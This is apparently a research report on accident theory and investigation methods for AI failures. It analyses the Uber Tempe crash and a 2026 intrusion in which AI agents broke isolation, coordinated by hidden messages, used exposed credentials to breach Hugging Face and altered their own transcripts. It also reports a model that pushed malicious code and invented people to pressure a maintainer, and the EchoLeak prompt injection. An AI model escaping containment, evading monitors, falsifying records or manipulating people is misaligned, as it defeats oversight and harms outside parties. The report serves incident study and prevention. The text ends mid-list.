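The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his accident theory after the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He singled out two features, interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts of a system affect one another in ways its operators cannot foresee or follow. Tight coupling means that trouble in one part spreads before anyone can step in. An Encyclopedia.com entry, *Normal Accidents*, illustrates both with Lake Peigneur in Louisiana, where the lake, an oil rig and a mine affected one another in ways that none of the operators understood. The lake drained in seven hours, but nobody died.

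Perrow called such events system accidents, or normal accidents, and defined them as requiring both features. Other disasters can happen without both. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, as Perrow points out in an article also titled *Normal Accidents*, so its failure is a component failure that people can understand. A dam failure above Johnstown, Pennsylvania, killed more than 2,000 people in 1889.

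His bolder claim is that the two features are sufficient for an accident. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, summarise it as saying that any system with both features will inevitably have a system accident. This claim is very hard to refute because it sets no time limit. If a plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a major accident each year, the chance of at least one is 0.4% over 40 years and 95% over 30,000 years. Inevitability also does not set complex systems apart, because a simple plant with the same yearly risk would have an accident just as inevitably.

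PSNet (2019), a patient-safety website run by a US health agency, gives a version of normal accident theory that data could refute. It says that a major accident becomes more probable over time, whatever people do to prevent it. The long fall in the rate of fatal airline accidents seems to contradict this if aviation counts as complex and tightly coupled, which is partly a matter of opinion. Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, objects that Perrow's concepts are too poorly defined for anyone to tell which accidents the theory covers, and that it covers very few.

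### Inadequate control

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argues that an accident can happen even when no part has failed. In her account, accidents happen when the people and devices that keep a system safe fail to enforce limits on what it may do. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies this account to AI and uses her definition of a hazard as a system state that, combined with some set of worst-case conditions, will lead to a loss. At the waterworks, the hazard would be a pump that can release a harmful dose, and the worst-case conditions would include the fouled sensor and the absent supervisor.

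A hazard and worst-case conditions are together sufficient for an accident, by definition. Inadequate control is also necessary by definition if any accident counts as proof of it. Leveson's method can avoid this circularity because her analysts write down a system's safety limits in advance. A loss that occurred while the system stayed within every written limit would be a counterexample, and engineers would learn from it that their list of limits was incomplete.

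### Organisations with few accidents

Some organisations ran complex, tightly coupled systems for years without a major accident, which was an obvious difficulty for Perrow's theory. A group of researchers, many at Berkeley, studied these "high-reliability organisations", including aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres. Williams and Yampolskiy list traits that the psychologist Karl Weick found in them, such as putting safety first, building in redundancy, and training constantly, often by simulation.

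Perrow argued that an organisation cannot reduce both complexity and tight coupling. Central control makes a system simpler but couples it more tightly, while decentralising decisions loosens the coupling but adds complexity. The high-reliability researchers replied that an organisation can reduce both by leaving decisions to the people on the spot and giving everyone the same goals and training.

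Perrow's supporters can say that an organisation with a clean record has been lucky so far, or that it has changed its system. Perrow thought the latter had happened in air traffic control, where better organisation and technology had reduced both complexity and coupling. When a reliable organisation has an accident, Weick's supporters can say that it had stopped behaving like a reliable organisation. Scott Sagan's history of near misses with American nuclear weapons fits either view, since the near misses can be read as luck or as defences that held. Researchers could settle the dispute more easily if they first rated organisations on complexity, coupling and Weick's traits, then waited to see which had accidents.

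Williams and Yampolskiy report that Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reconcile the theories by considering how organisations change over time. A new organisation follows its procedures, but over the years staff find quicker ways to work, and local practice drifts from the written rules. This does little harm until an emergency or special mission suddenly requires everyone to coordinate closely, and they no longer can. Shrivastava and colleagues hold that such drift is necessary for a normal accident, so a normal accident at a plant too new to have drifted would refute their claim.

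*Beyond Normal Accidents*, a paper on MIT's website for Leveson's method, calls Perrow needlessly pessimistic and argues that some high-reliability advice could itself lead to accidents.

### Carrying the theories to AI

Williams and Yampolskiy were early in applying these ideas to AI. They argued that adding AI to a system makes it harder for operators to understand, which raises the risk of normal accidents. One of their examples is the adaptive controllers of the 1970s and 1980s, which adjusted themselves to the machinery they ran. During long quiet periods, a controller's input varied too little to keep its settings accurate, so they drifted until the machinery suddenly began to oscillate, even though no part had broken. The oscillation then gave the controller the information it needed to correct its settings, and the machinery steadied.

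*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about a healthcare model that selected patients for extra care. Its developers used past spending as a measure of how ill people were. In the United States, less was spent on Black patients for the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs while working as designed. This harmed patients but fell well short of a catastrophe.

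Kroll and colleagues also list organisational preconditions of disaster, including constant rush, weak internal controls and a culture in which nobody reports bad news. They write that these are common in the information technology sector. That may be a good reason to worry about the sector, but factors this common are weak evidence about what caused a particular failure.

### Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX

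Barkett and colleagues make the most direct attempt to draw common conditions from past disasters and apply them to AI companies. They name four mechanisms:

- production pressure, which shifts the burden of proof onto anyone who urges caution
- false assurance from prior success
- structural secrecy, in which division of labour and hierarchy keep safety information from the people who could act on it
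- erosion of independent oversight

The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol warned that cold could make the rubber seals in the booster rockets fail. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven astronauts. Earlier flights had come back with eroded seals, and each safe return had made the next launch easier to approve. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open, and the operators could not work out what was happening inside the reactor because their instruments gave contradictory readings. Their training had not covered that combination of faults. Nobody died from the direct effects of radiation.

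Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had wanted to compete quickly with a new Airbus, so it fitted larger engines to an old design instead of starting afresh. It added software called MCAS to offset the change in handling. MCAS began as a minor system that would act only when the nose pitched steeply upward, but during development Boeing gave it more authority and made it rely on a single sensor. On both flights that sensor gave false readings, MCAS kept pushing the nose down, and the pilots could not override it.

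Boeing's own employees did much of the safety work for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and FAA managers overruled agency engineers who raised concerns. Kroll and colleagues add that Boeing cited the software's success in a military tanker as evidence that it was safe, although the version in the MAX differed in important ways that pilots did not know about.

MCAS probably does not count as AI. Kroll and colleagues define an AI system as a whole arrangement of people and technology, built partly from "learned models and automated routines". MCAS was an automated routine, but it applied rules written by engineers and learned nothing from data. The preamble to the EU's AI Act also excludes software that only executes rules written by people. Under a broader definition, one of the deadliest software failures on record would count as an AI incident, and whether its 346 deaths were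 a catastrophe would depend on how many deaths count as "mass" deaths.

Barkett and colleagues conclude that the three disasters share a pattern of drift that all four mechanisms enabled, but their case studies do not quite show this. The Challenger account is mainly about schedule pressure and past success, and it notes that engineers had openly documented the damage to the seals. The Three Mile Island account is about information that never reached the right people, and it describes no commercial or schedule pressure. Barkett and colleagues even write that the mechanisms "appeared singly" in these cases. If that were literally true, no mechanism would be present in all three disasters, so none would be necessary. More likely, each account emphasizes one mechanism and gives little detail about the others, so we cannot tell which were absent.

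Even if all four mechanisms had been present in all three disasters, the 95% upper bound on the share of disasters that lack a given mechanism would still be 63%. That bound assumes a random sample, but Barkett and colleagues chose these disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly. It helps that the cases come from different industries and decades, as Dion recommended.

The larger gap is the lack of a comparison group. Production pressure may be just as common in engineering organisations that never have a disaster. A better study would include aircraft that reached the market under similar competition, with similar delegation to the manufacturer, and did not crash. The shuttle programme offers a partial comparison, because shuttles flew repeatedly with eroding seals before Challenger. This shows that tolerating the damage was not sufficient for disaster.

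Barkett and colleagues attribute the Three Mile Island accident to workarounds that had become habits over years, but the damaged reactor had entered commercial service only three months before the accident. Its operators may have brought such habits from elsewhere. If they did not, the accident is evidence against the idea that disasters need a long period of drift.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their cases show how the mechanisms operate but not how often they lead to failure. They also admit that the evidence from AI companies is ambiguous, because a company that revises its safety policy may be lowering its standards or learning from experience. They propose checking whether revisions follow new safety findings, which would suggest learning, or a competitor's release, which would suggest drift.

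### Means, motive and opportunity

Other researchers start from an outcome they fear. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, asked whether AI agents inside leading companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run without people's knowledge or permission. It borrowed the categories of means, motive and opportunity from criminal investigation. Means are the harmful actions the agents could take, motive is whether they might attempt them, and opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that would be hard to shut down.

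Separating means, motive and opportunity works well for assessing risk in advance, because evaluators can look for each factor separately. It is less useful for explaining a failure afterwards. Any attempt that succeeded must have had the means and the opportunity, so only motive could turn out to be absent. A catastrophe also does not need a motive. The software in the 737 MAX had none, and neither would a chlorine controller that relied on a fouled sensor.

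Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, turned a similar scheme into a score. They measured misaligned motive, harmful capability and the ability to evade monitoring in 13 AI models, then multiplied the three results. Multiplying builds in the assumption that all three are necessary, because a model that scores zero on any factor scores zero overall. They compared the scores with how often the models failed in 400 simulated cases, where no real harm could occur. The correlation was 0.84 across models, but 0.57 when they compared individual scenarios.

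The score predicts failures fairly well, at least in simulation, but the experiment could not show that the three factors (motive, capability and evasion) are necessary. Every scenario combined all three. A case also counted as a failure only if the model completed the harmful task and the monitor missed it, so no failure without evasion could appear in the results. A test of necessity would need scenarios with one factor missing and a definition of failure that does not depend on that factor.

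*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that researchers have not agreed on which capabilities and tendencies could bring about a loss of control, and it recommends limiting where AI systems are deployed and what they are permitted to do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) discusses capability, autonomy, access, persistence, strategic competence and weak safeguards, but says that not every route to catastrophe needs all of them. For example, a system with little autonomy could help a malicious user, and a system without persistence could do enormous damage in a single action.

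### A sufficient set of conditions

The most explicit proposal comes from Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. It concerns a fast catastrophe, in which a superintelligent system gains world-shaping power within minutes to a couple of weeks. Luuk writes the conditions as a chain:

$$T_1 \wedge \big(T_{2a} \vee (T_{2b} \wedge T_{3a})\big) \wedge T_{4a} \wedge T_5 \wedge T_{6a} \Rightarrow Z^{*}$$

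A superintelligent system exists ($T_1$). It either has the knowledge it needs ($T_{2a}$), or lacks it ($T_{2b}$) and acquires it quickly ($T_{3a}$). It quickly uses that knowledge to gain control of something that could cause a catastrophe ($T_{4a}$). Control and knowledge together enable it to cause the catastrophe ($T_5$), and it soon misuses that ability ($T_{6a}$), leading to the outcome $Z^{*}$.

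Luuk says at one point that a fast catastrophe "requires" such a conjunction, but also says that the chain is sufficient but not necessary. A catastrophe could be unintended, as when an experiment sets off a runaway process, or could develop over months. In Mackie's terms, the chain is one of several sets of conditions, each sufficient for a catastrophe.

A different part of Luuk's paper comes closer to a necessary condition. It describes a system's impact as the sum of three pathways, where $I$ is intelligence, $K$ is knowledge and $C$ is control, meaning the actions a system is able and permitted to take:

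$$IKC + KC + C = C\,(IK + K + 1)$$

Every term in Luuk's formula for impact includes control, so a system with no control has no impact. Control alone can produce an impact, even without intelligence or knowledge. This follows from Luuk's assumptions rather than from data, and it is nearly trivial, since a system that can't do anything can't cause harm. It would be more useful to know how much control a catastrophe requires, which necessary condition analysis could address with enough data. Researchers would have to measure control at the moment of harm, because a system may gain access that nobody meant to give it.

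### Candidate conditions

Each condition below is proposed as necessary for a catastrophic AI failure and is worded so that incident coders could check it against evidence from before or during the event. Until a clear catastrophe occurs, researchers can test the conditions only on lesser incidents. A lesser incident that happened without one of the conditions would make it less plausible that the condition is necessary for a catastrophe, but would not refute it.

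| Idea | Condition to test | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored warning | Someone had reported the hazard in writing at least a month earlier, and nobody had fixed it | There was no such report |
| Complexity with tight coupling | Two or more faults interacted, and operators could not explain the problem while there was still time to stop it | Operators understood the problem in time, or there was only one fault |
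| Latent failure | At least one safeguard fell short of its own written specification before the trigger | Every safeguard met its specification |
| Normalization of deviance | Staff had broken a written safety limit at least twice without harm, and managers had let them continue | Staff had kept to every limit, or the failure followed the first breach |
| Inadequate control | The system broke a safety limit that engineers had written down in advance | The system kept within every written limit |
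| Motive | The AI system pursued a goal that nobody had given it | The system caused the harm by following instructions or by making an error |
| Control without approval | The AI system could take the harmful action without a person approving it | A person had to approve the action, and did |
| Evasion of monitoring | No monitor flagged the action before the harm began | A monitor flagged it, and the harm still followed |

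## Investigations of single incidents

Researchers need detailed records to check the conditions proposed by accident theory, and the most detailed records come from investigations of single incidents. Two investigations of AI failures are unusually thorough, though neither failure came close to a catastrophe. One concerns an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The other concerns an intrusion into the company Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI agents in July 2026, which exposed private code and data but caused no reported injuries.

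### From a timeline to a graph

Investigators usually begin with a timeline, which shows the order of events but not which ones contributed to the accident. Why-because analysis, which Peter Ladkin and colleagues at Bielefeld University developed in the 1990s, turns the timeline into a graph of causes. The investigator writes down the accident, asks which events and conditions led directly to it, and draws an arrow from each one to the accident. They then repeat the process for each cause, stopping when further answers would have no practical use.

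Every arrow in the graph has to pass a counterfactual test, which applies the but-for test to one link at a time and keeps everything else as close as possible to what really happened. The investigator also checks whether the causes listed for each effect were together enough to produce it. At the waterworks, a fouled sensor and an absent supervisor are not enough to cause an overdose, because an automatic check on the dose could still have prevented it, so the lack of that check has to go into the graph too.

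A factor can pass the test at every link and still not be a but-for cause of the final outcome. Suppose the fouled sensor leads to a bad dose but also sets off an alarm, which brings a supervisor, who stops the pump in time. Without the fouled sensor there would have been no alarm, and without the alarm people would have been poisoned. But the town would also have been safe with a clean sensor, because there would have been no bad dose. An investigator who traces an accident back to a decision made years earlier should therefore test that decision against the accident itself, as well as against the next event in the chain.

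### Fault trees and cut sets

A why-because graph describes one accident, while a fault tree covers every way engineers think a given failure could happen. They put the failure at the top and join the events below it with AND gates, where all the events are needed, and OR gates, where any one is enough. They then derive the tree's minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that bring about the failure. Each cut set corresponds to one bracket in Mackie's formula for the house fire.

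Suppose an overdose requires a full tank ($T$), a wrong command to the pump, no automatic check ($C$), and a supervisor who does not step in. The wrong command can come from a fouled sensor ($S$) or a software error ($E$). The supervisor may fail to step in because they are absent ($A$) or trust the system too much ($B$).

$$O = T \wedge (S \vee E) \wedge C \wedge (A \vee B)$$

This tree has four minimal cut sets: $\{T,S,C,A\}$, $\{T,S,C,B\}$, $\{T,E,C,A\}$ and $\{T,E,C,B\}$. The full tank and the missing check appear in all four, so both look necessary. But a check could also exist and have its limit set too high. Adding that event under an OR gate with $C$ gives eight minimal cut sets, and only the full tank appears in all of them. A fault tree can show what is necessary according to the people who drew it, but one overlooked event can change the answer.

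### The records an investigator needs

AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers, can leave detailed records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the possible causes of agent incidents into three kinds and matches each to the records that could reveal it.

| Kind of factor | Examples | Useful records |
|---|---|---|
| System | Training data, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions, the software connecting a model to its tools | Technical documentation, logs of changes, the standing instructions, logs from the connecting software |
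| Contextual | An unclear task, a faulty tool, malicious text on a web page | The user's instructions, the content the agent received, details of the tools and their errors |
| Cognitive | Missing or misreading information, choosing a bad action, carrying out an action badly | The agent's written reasoning and its actions |

An agent's actions and written reasoning can also give evidence of the other two kinds of factor. The reasoning is not fully reliable, because the steps a model writes down do not always match the process that produced its answer.

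Ezell and colleagues apply the scheme to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker obtain confidential data by hiding instructions in an email. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. It was a near miss, since the public account describes no harm to customers. From public information, Ezell and colleagues identified a likely factor of each kind: weak filtering, the malicious email, and Copilot's failure to reject the hidden instructions. They could not tell whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions for the user's own or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. Answering that would require the activity logs and the model's reasoning, which only Microsoft could supply.

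The framework produces hypotheses that an investigator still has to test, and the records needed to test them may already have been deleted. Ezell and colleagues note that Anthropic kept most inputs and outputs for only 30 days by default. They recommend that developers keep complete logs for longer if an incident needs further investigation.

### The Tempe crash

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with its experimental driving system was travelling at about 44 mph as a 49-year-old woman pushed a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. An Uber employee in the driver's seat was supposed to take over if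 needed.

The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system classified her as a vehicle. Over the next four seconds it switched repeatedly between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". Each time it switched, it discarded her earlier positions, so it kept predicting that she would stay still or move along the neighbouring lane. The system's designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

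At 1.2 seconds before impact, the system calculated that a bicycle was directly in the car's path. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking, to prevent sudden stops for false alarms. It had also ruled out maximum braking when braking could only soften a crash. The car hit the woman at 39 mph and killed her. Phone records show that the employee's account was streaming a television show. The employee had been looking down until about a second before impact, and she began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

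In a why-because graph, the death sits at the top and the collision just below it. Two arrows lead into the collision, from the woman's presence in the lane and from the car's failure to avoid her. Three arrows lead into that failure: Uber's software did not predict her path, Volvo's own emergency braking was off, and the employee did not step in. The software failure has two causes below it: the discarded tracking history and the lack of any allowance for people crossing mid-road. The employee's failure has three: the phone, Uber's rare checks on its staff, and its decision months earlier to put one employee in each car instead of two. The NTSB traced Uber's failings to a poor safety culture, which would go at the bottom.

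| Factor | What would have happened without it? | But-for cause of the collision? |
|---|---|---|
| The woman crossed at that point | Nobody would have been in the car's path | Yes |
| The employee was looking at her phone | She would have had a clear view of the woman for at least 5.6 seconds | Very probably |
| Uber's software mispredicted the woman's path | In Uber's simulation, revised software braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided her | Very probably |
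| Volvo's emergency braking was off | In Volvo's simulation, it avoided her in 17 of 20 variations | Probably |
| The software paused for one second | The braking that Uber allowed could no longer have prevented a collision | No |
| There was only one employee in the car | Nobody tested this | Unknown |
| Uber rarely checked on its employees | Nobody tested this | Unknown |
| Uber had a poor safety culture, and Arizona's oversight was weak | Nobody tested this | Unknown |

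The evidence that the employee could have stopped in time is strong. Police later drove the same car towards the site under the same lighting, and the driver could see an officer, posing as the pedestrian, from 637 feet (194 metres) away. That driver was expecting somebody and going at 5 mph, so the test was easier than the real task. But the woman was still 350 feet (107 metres) ahead when the radar detected her. Even a driver who took 2.5 seconds to react could have stopped within about 71 metres, by a rough calculation from the police's braking figure.

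Both simulations came from companies with an interest in the result. Volvo's assumed perfect sensors, and the car was going slightly faster than 43 mph, the maximum speed at which Volvo's pedestrian braking was designed to work. Uber's used software with several changes, so it cannot show which change mattered most. Uber also could not simply have left Volvo's braking on, because both companies considered it incompatible with Uber's driving system, as the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Engineers solved that problem only after the crash.

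The one-second pause shows why investigators have to specify the outcome. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, braking immediately within Uber's limits would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph. The car would still have hit the woman, but she might have lived. The pause may therefore have been a but-for cause of her death but not of the collision.

The NTSB named the employee's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's failings as contributing factors. The but-for test does not justify that ranking, since working software, active emergency braking or an attentive employee would each probably have prevented the collision.

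None of the three failures is necessary for every such crash. An attentive employee can still be looking in the wrong direction at the critical moment. In three of Volvo's 20 variations of the crash, the car hit the woman even with emergency braking on, though at less than 10 mph. The software's weakness was also not enough to cause a crash by itself. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and employees said they routinely encountered people crossing away from crosswalks.

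### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to OpenAI's technical report, each agent was supposed to work in isolation and without internet access. But the agents could install software packages through an internal service they all shared.

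During training in May, agents started using this service to leave notes for one another. By 26 May some had also used it to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed around that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. The agents' heavy traffic crashed the service on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, fixed the flaw that agents had used to take control of it, and resumed testing on 7 July.

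By 8 July agents had reached the internet again and set up a new message board. Over the following days they found login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online. They used these to break into the company's production systems, where they obtained credentials and copied private code and data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI found evidence of its agents' involvement four days later.

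Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then went to OpenAI's offices to study the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

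OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Wijk and colleagues also emphasise the shared service and the launch of tens of thousands of agents at once. OpenAI had also switched off some of the safeguards that its customers' versions have. These explanations are all plausible, but the evidence that removing a factor would have made a difference is much stronger for some factors than for others.

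### Conditions with counterfactual support

Impossible tasks have some of the best support. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw. OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, yet 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from this group. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as any other to come up on the board:

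$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

If the two groups of tasks were otherwise alike, the probability of necessity would be at least $1 - 1/47$, or 0.98, for an unsolved task that came up on the board. But agents probably also spent longer on the unsolved tasks, so the groups were not quite alike. The remaining 7% of tasks look like counterexamples to the claim that an agent seeks help only when its task is impossible, though some of these may have been impossible too. If at least 30% of tasks are impossible, models should have failed on more than 22%, unless some reached the right answer by an unintended route.

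OpenAI also set different limits on how much agents could reason, and agents with higher limits were more likely to join the message board. Because OpenAI set the limits itself, the comparison is somewhat like an experiment. It supports the claim that longer runs raised the risk, but does not show that a long run was necessary.

The July repairs provided a stronger, though unplanned, test. OpenAI removed the login that the agents had shared, blocked the flaw they had exploited and wiped the old messages. Agents then found another way to reach the internet and another way to communicate, so none of the three was necessary for an escape. However, OpenAI had trained some of these agents while the earlier message board was active, so they may have learned the habit then.

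Some experimental evidence also supports OpenAI's safety instructions for customers' agents. After the incident, the company measured how often models tried to compromise infrastructure outside their task. In preliminary tests, the rate could fall to less than 1% of its original level when OpenAI used the instructions and surrounding software from its coding product. If the same reduction applied to the 700 agents that joined the attack, about seven would remain. That might have been too few to carry out such a complex operation, although a single agent found the credentials that made it possible.

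### Conditions that rest mainly on argument

The shared package service was probably a but-for cause, because agents used it both to communicate and to get out. Nobody has shown, though, that they would have found no other route without it. The service was not necessary for misuse of Hugging Face accounts in general. In May, agents in a different training run, which had permission to use the web through another OpenAI system, used exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face.

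The number of agents may have mattered because they could share the risks. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances at a task, so that others could learn from the result. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that a single long-running agent probably could not have, but say it is hard to be sure without further experiments. The escape may not have needed a group, since in OpenAI's timeline agents reached the internet on 8 July, about 16 hours before the first confirmed message on the rebuilt service. A test with fewer agents might therefore have prevented the attack on Hugging Face but not the escape.

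About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The other 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. These shares don't show that the research model was more prone to attack, because OpenAI has not published how many copies of each model it launched. At least one Sol agent ran its own code on a Hugging Face server, so an agent did not have to be a copy of the research model to take part. But that agent was reproducing a method that others had already found, and Sol agents might never have got that far on their own.

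OpenAI also claims that the safeguards in its products "would have detected the Hugging Face incident as unsafe". It gives three reasons: its cybersecurity filters would have flagged the models' responses in ExploitGym; an automatic reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions in a preliminary test on real records from a sample of the runs; and its newer monitoring, if it had been running at the time, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Assessing the safeguards was beyond the external investigators' scope, although they thought the filters would probably have blocked many of the actions.

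Even if all three claims are right, detection does not guarantee prevention. In June an alert reached the staff responsible, and they let the run continue. OpenAI had also switched off its filters to measure what its models could do, and a filter that blocked dangerous cybersecurity work would have blocked much of the test.

Another possible but-for cause was the agents' mistaken assumption that an automated scorer would read their logs and reject answers obtained by cheating. Within hours of setting up the main message board, they had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task. Submitting it would have earned a passing score, but they did not do so because they expected the scorer to reject it. OpenAI was running no such check, and the attack grew largely out of the agents' attempts to find out how the imaginary check worked.

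Clearer information about the scoring might therefore have prevented the attack, although it would also have made cheating easier. However, an AI analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer and 89 as seeking solutions or records of other attempts. Either goal alone might have been enough for many agents, so clearer information about the scoring might not have stopped them.

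### What the outside investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues spent six days on site over three visits. They agreed seven questions with OpenAI, which also chose the dates they would cover. The questions excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards worked, how far the intrusion spread and how well OpenAI responded. In Ezell and colleagues' terms, this left them with good evidence on contextual and cognitive factors but very little on system factors. OpenAI's own report covers training and describes an increase in cheating and in probing of infrastructure, but the outside investigators did not check this account.

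They also could not run the research model, because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident. Nobody outside the company could therefore repeat the episode with one condition changed, which would have been the most direct test of the explanations above.

What the investigators found depended on how much evidence they had. OpenAI later estimated that the transcripts available on the second visit covered about 30% of the relevant agent activity. On the third visit the investigators received about 1,200 more transcripts, which brought their coverage to a little over 90%. They learned only then that some agents had altered the record of their own actions, adding false entries to about 7% of the transcripts. All the alterations they found were small and obvious tests, but more skilful ones would have been harder to spot.

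The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The investigators found no case of deliberate deception by the agents assisting them, but could not rule it out.

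OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators said that, apart from redactions described in the text, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. They also acknowledged that wanting to keep companies willing to invite investigators had influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

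### Proposals for fuller investigations

METR had already proposed a broader kind of investigation, covering three questions that this one left out: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. Answers to all three would help with claims of necessity, because a wider pattern could contain counterexamples, the agents' behaviour in other circumstances would show which conditions matter, and the training history could reveal a cause that many incidents share.

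A company can refuse or narrow such an investigation. This is the main argument for giving a public body powers like those of the NTSB, which Congress made responsible for investigating transport accidents and which can issue subpoenas. The Tempe case shows why access to outside records matters. The employee said her personal phone had been in her purse and she had been attending to the car's control tablet, but data from the tablet and records that police obtained from streaming services contradicted her. The NTSB also does not assign legal blame, and US law bars its reports as evidence in lawsuits over an accident, which may make witnesses more willing to talk.

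Legal powers alone would not be enough for an AI accident board. The NTSB took 20 months to publish its report, long enough for a company to replace an AI model several times. It also had to rely on Uber and Volvo for the simulations that provide some of its best counterfactual evidence. An AI accident board would need its own access to the models, and enough technical staff and computing power to run such tests itself.

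### What one case can settle

A single well-documented case can refute the claim that a condition is necessary. The fatal 2018 Uber crash in Tempe shows that a serious AI incident does not require a system with a harmful goal of its own, because Uber's software was only following its route. This does not refute the claim that catastrophes require such a goal, but it makes that claim harder to defend.

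It is less clear whether the same case involved inadequate control, which the previous section defined as breaking a safety limit that engineers had written down in advance. The car kept to Uber's limits on speed, roads and weather, but the employee supervising it was breaking Uber's written rule against using a phone. The condition was present if "the system" includes the employee, but if it includes only the car, the case appears to be a counterexample to the claim that inadequate control is necessary. Researchers would have to decide what counts as part of the system before they look at the case.

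Two other conditions were present in both incidents. The AI system could take the harmful action without a person's approval, and the company had not fully dealt with an earlier warning. Uber had caught 18 employees breaking its phone policy in less than a year, and OpenAI staff had seen agents using the message board six weeks before the intrusion. Because both incidents shared these conditions, they are worth testing in other cases.

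They are still only two cases. If they were a random sample, the 95% upper bound on the share of such incidents that lack a given condition would be 78%, compared with 95% for one case. More detail about the Tempe crash could correct a mistake in how researchers code it, but only more incidents could lower the bound.

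## Experiments that repeat an incident with one condition changed

A re-run repeats an incident with one condition changed, using the same AI model or a similar one. The developer has the trained model on file, and the record of an incident often contains everything the model had read up to a given moment. A researcher can load both, change a line of text and let the model continue. This is much easier than repeating the Tempe crash, where nobody could send the same car down the same street with the same employee and pedestrian and remove only the phone. The re-runs published so far cover near misses, lesser incidents and invented scenarios, so none of them tests a catastrophe directly.

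### What a re-run measures

A model's output is partly random, so runs from the same starting point can end differently. Researchers therefore repeat the run many times and report a rate. If a model attacks in 60% of runs with some factor present and in 10% without it, the factor makes attacks more likely. The researchers decide which runs have the factor, so there is no confounding as long as adding or removing it changes nothing else. The rate without the factor is the $P(y_{x'})$ in Tian and Pearl's formula, a quantity that accident investigators can rarely measure.

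Showing that a factor matters takes far fewer runs than showing that it is necessary. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of runs. If removing a factor made no difference, the chance of 14 clean runs in a row would be under 5%, so 14 clean runs are decent evidence that the factor matters. But the misbehavior rate without the factor could still be as high as 19% (the 95% upper confidence bound), and lowering that bound to 0.1% takes nearly 3,000 clean runs. Even a 0.1% rate would mean about 1,000 failures in a million runs.

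Re-runs are good for finding counterexamples because researchers don't have to wait for another accident. However, 3,000 runs from a single starting point sample only one situation, so they provide little evidence about what the same model would do with another task or set of tools.

### The attack on a software project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models. In July 2026 it gave seven models a hacking exercise in which they had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how some of them targeted real people instead. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic offers only to selected organisations, submitted malicious code to an unrelated open-source project. It then invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found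 no resulting harm, which makes this a near miss.

Even before any re-runs, the total number of runs in the exercise was known, so it was possible to calculate how often models went beyond the permitted scope. Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). The other five models did so in none of their 44 runs, which puts an upper bound of about 7% on their combined rate.

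UK AISI listed several contributing factors:

- the agent's persistence
- a hard task, which faulty instructions sometimes made to look impossible within the rules
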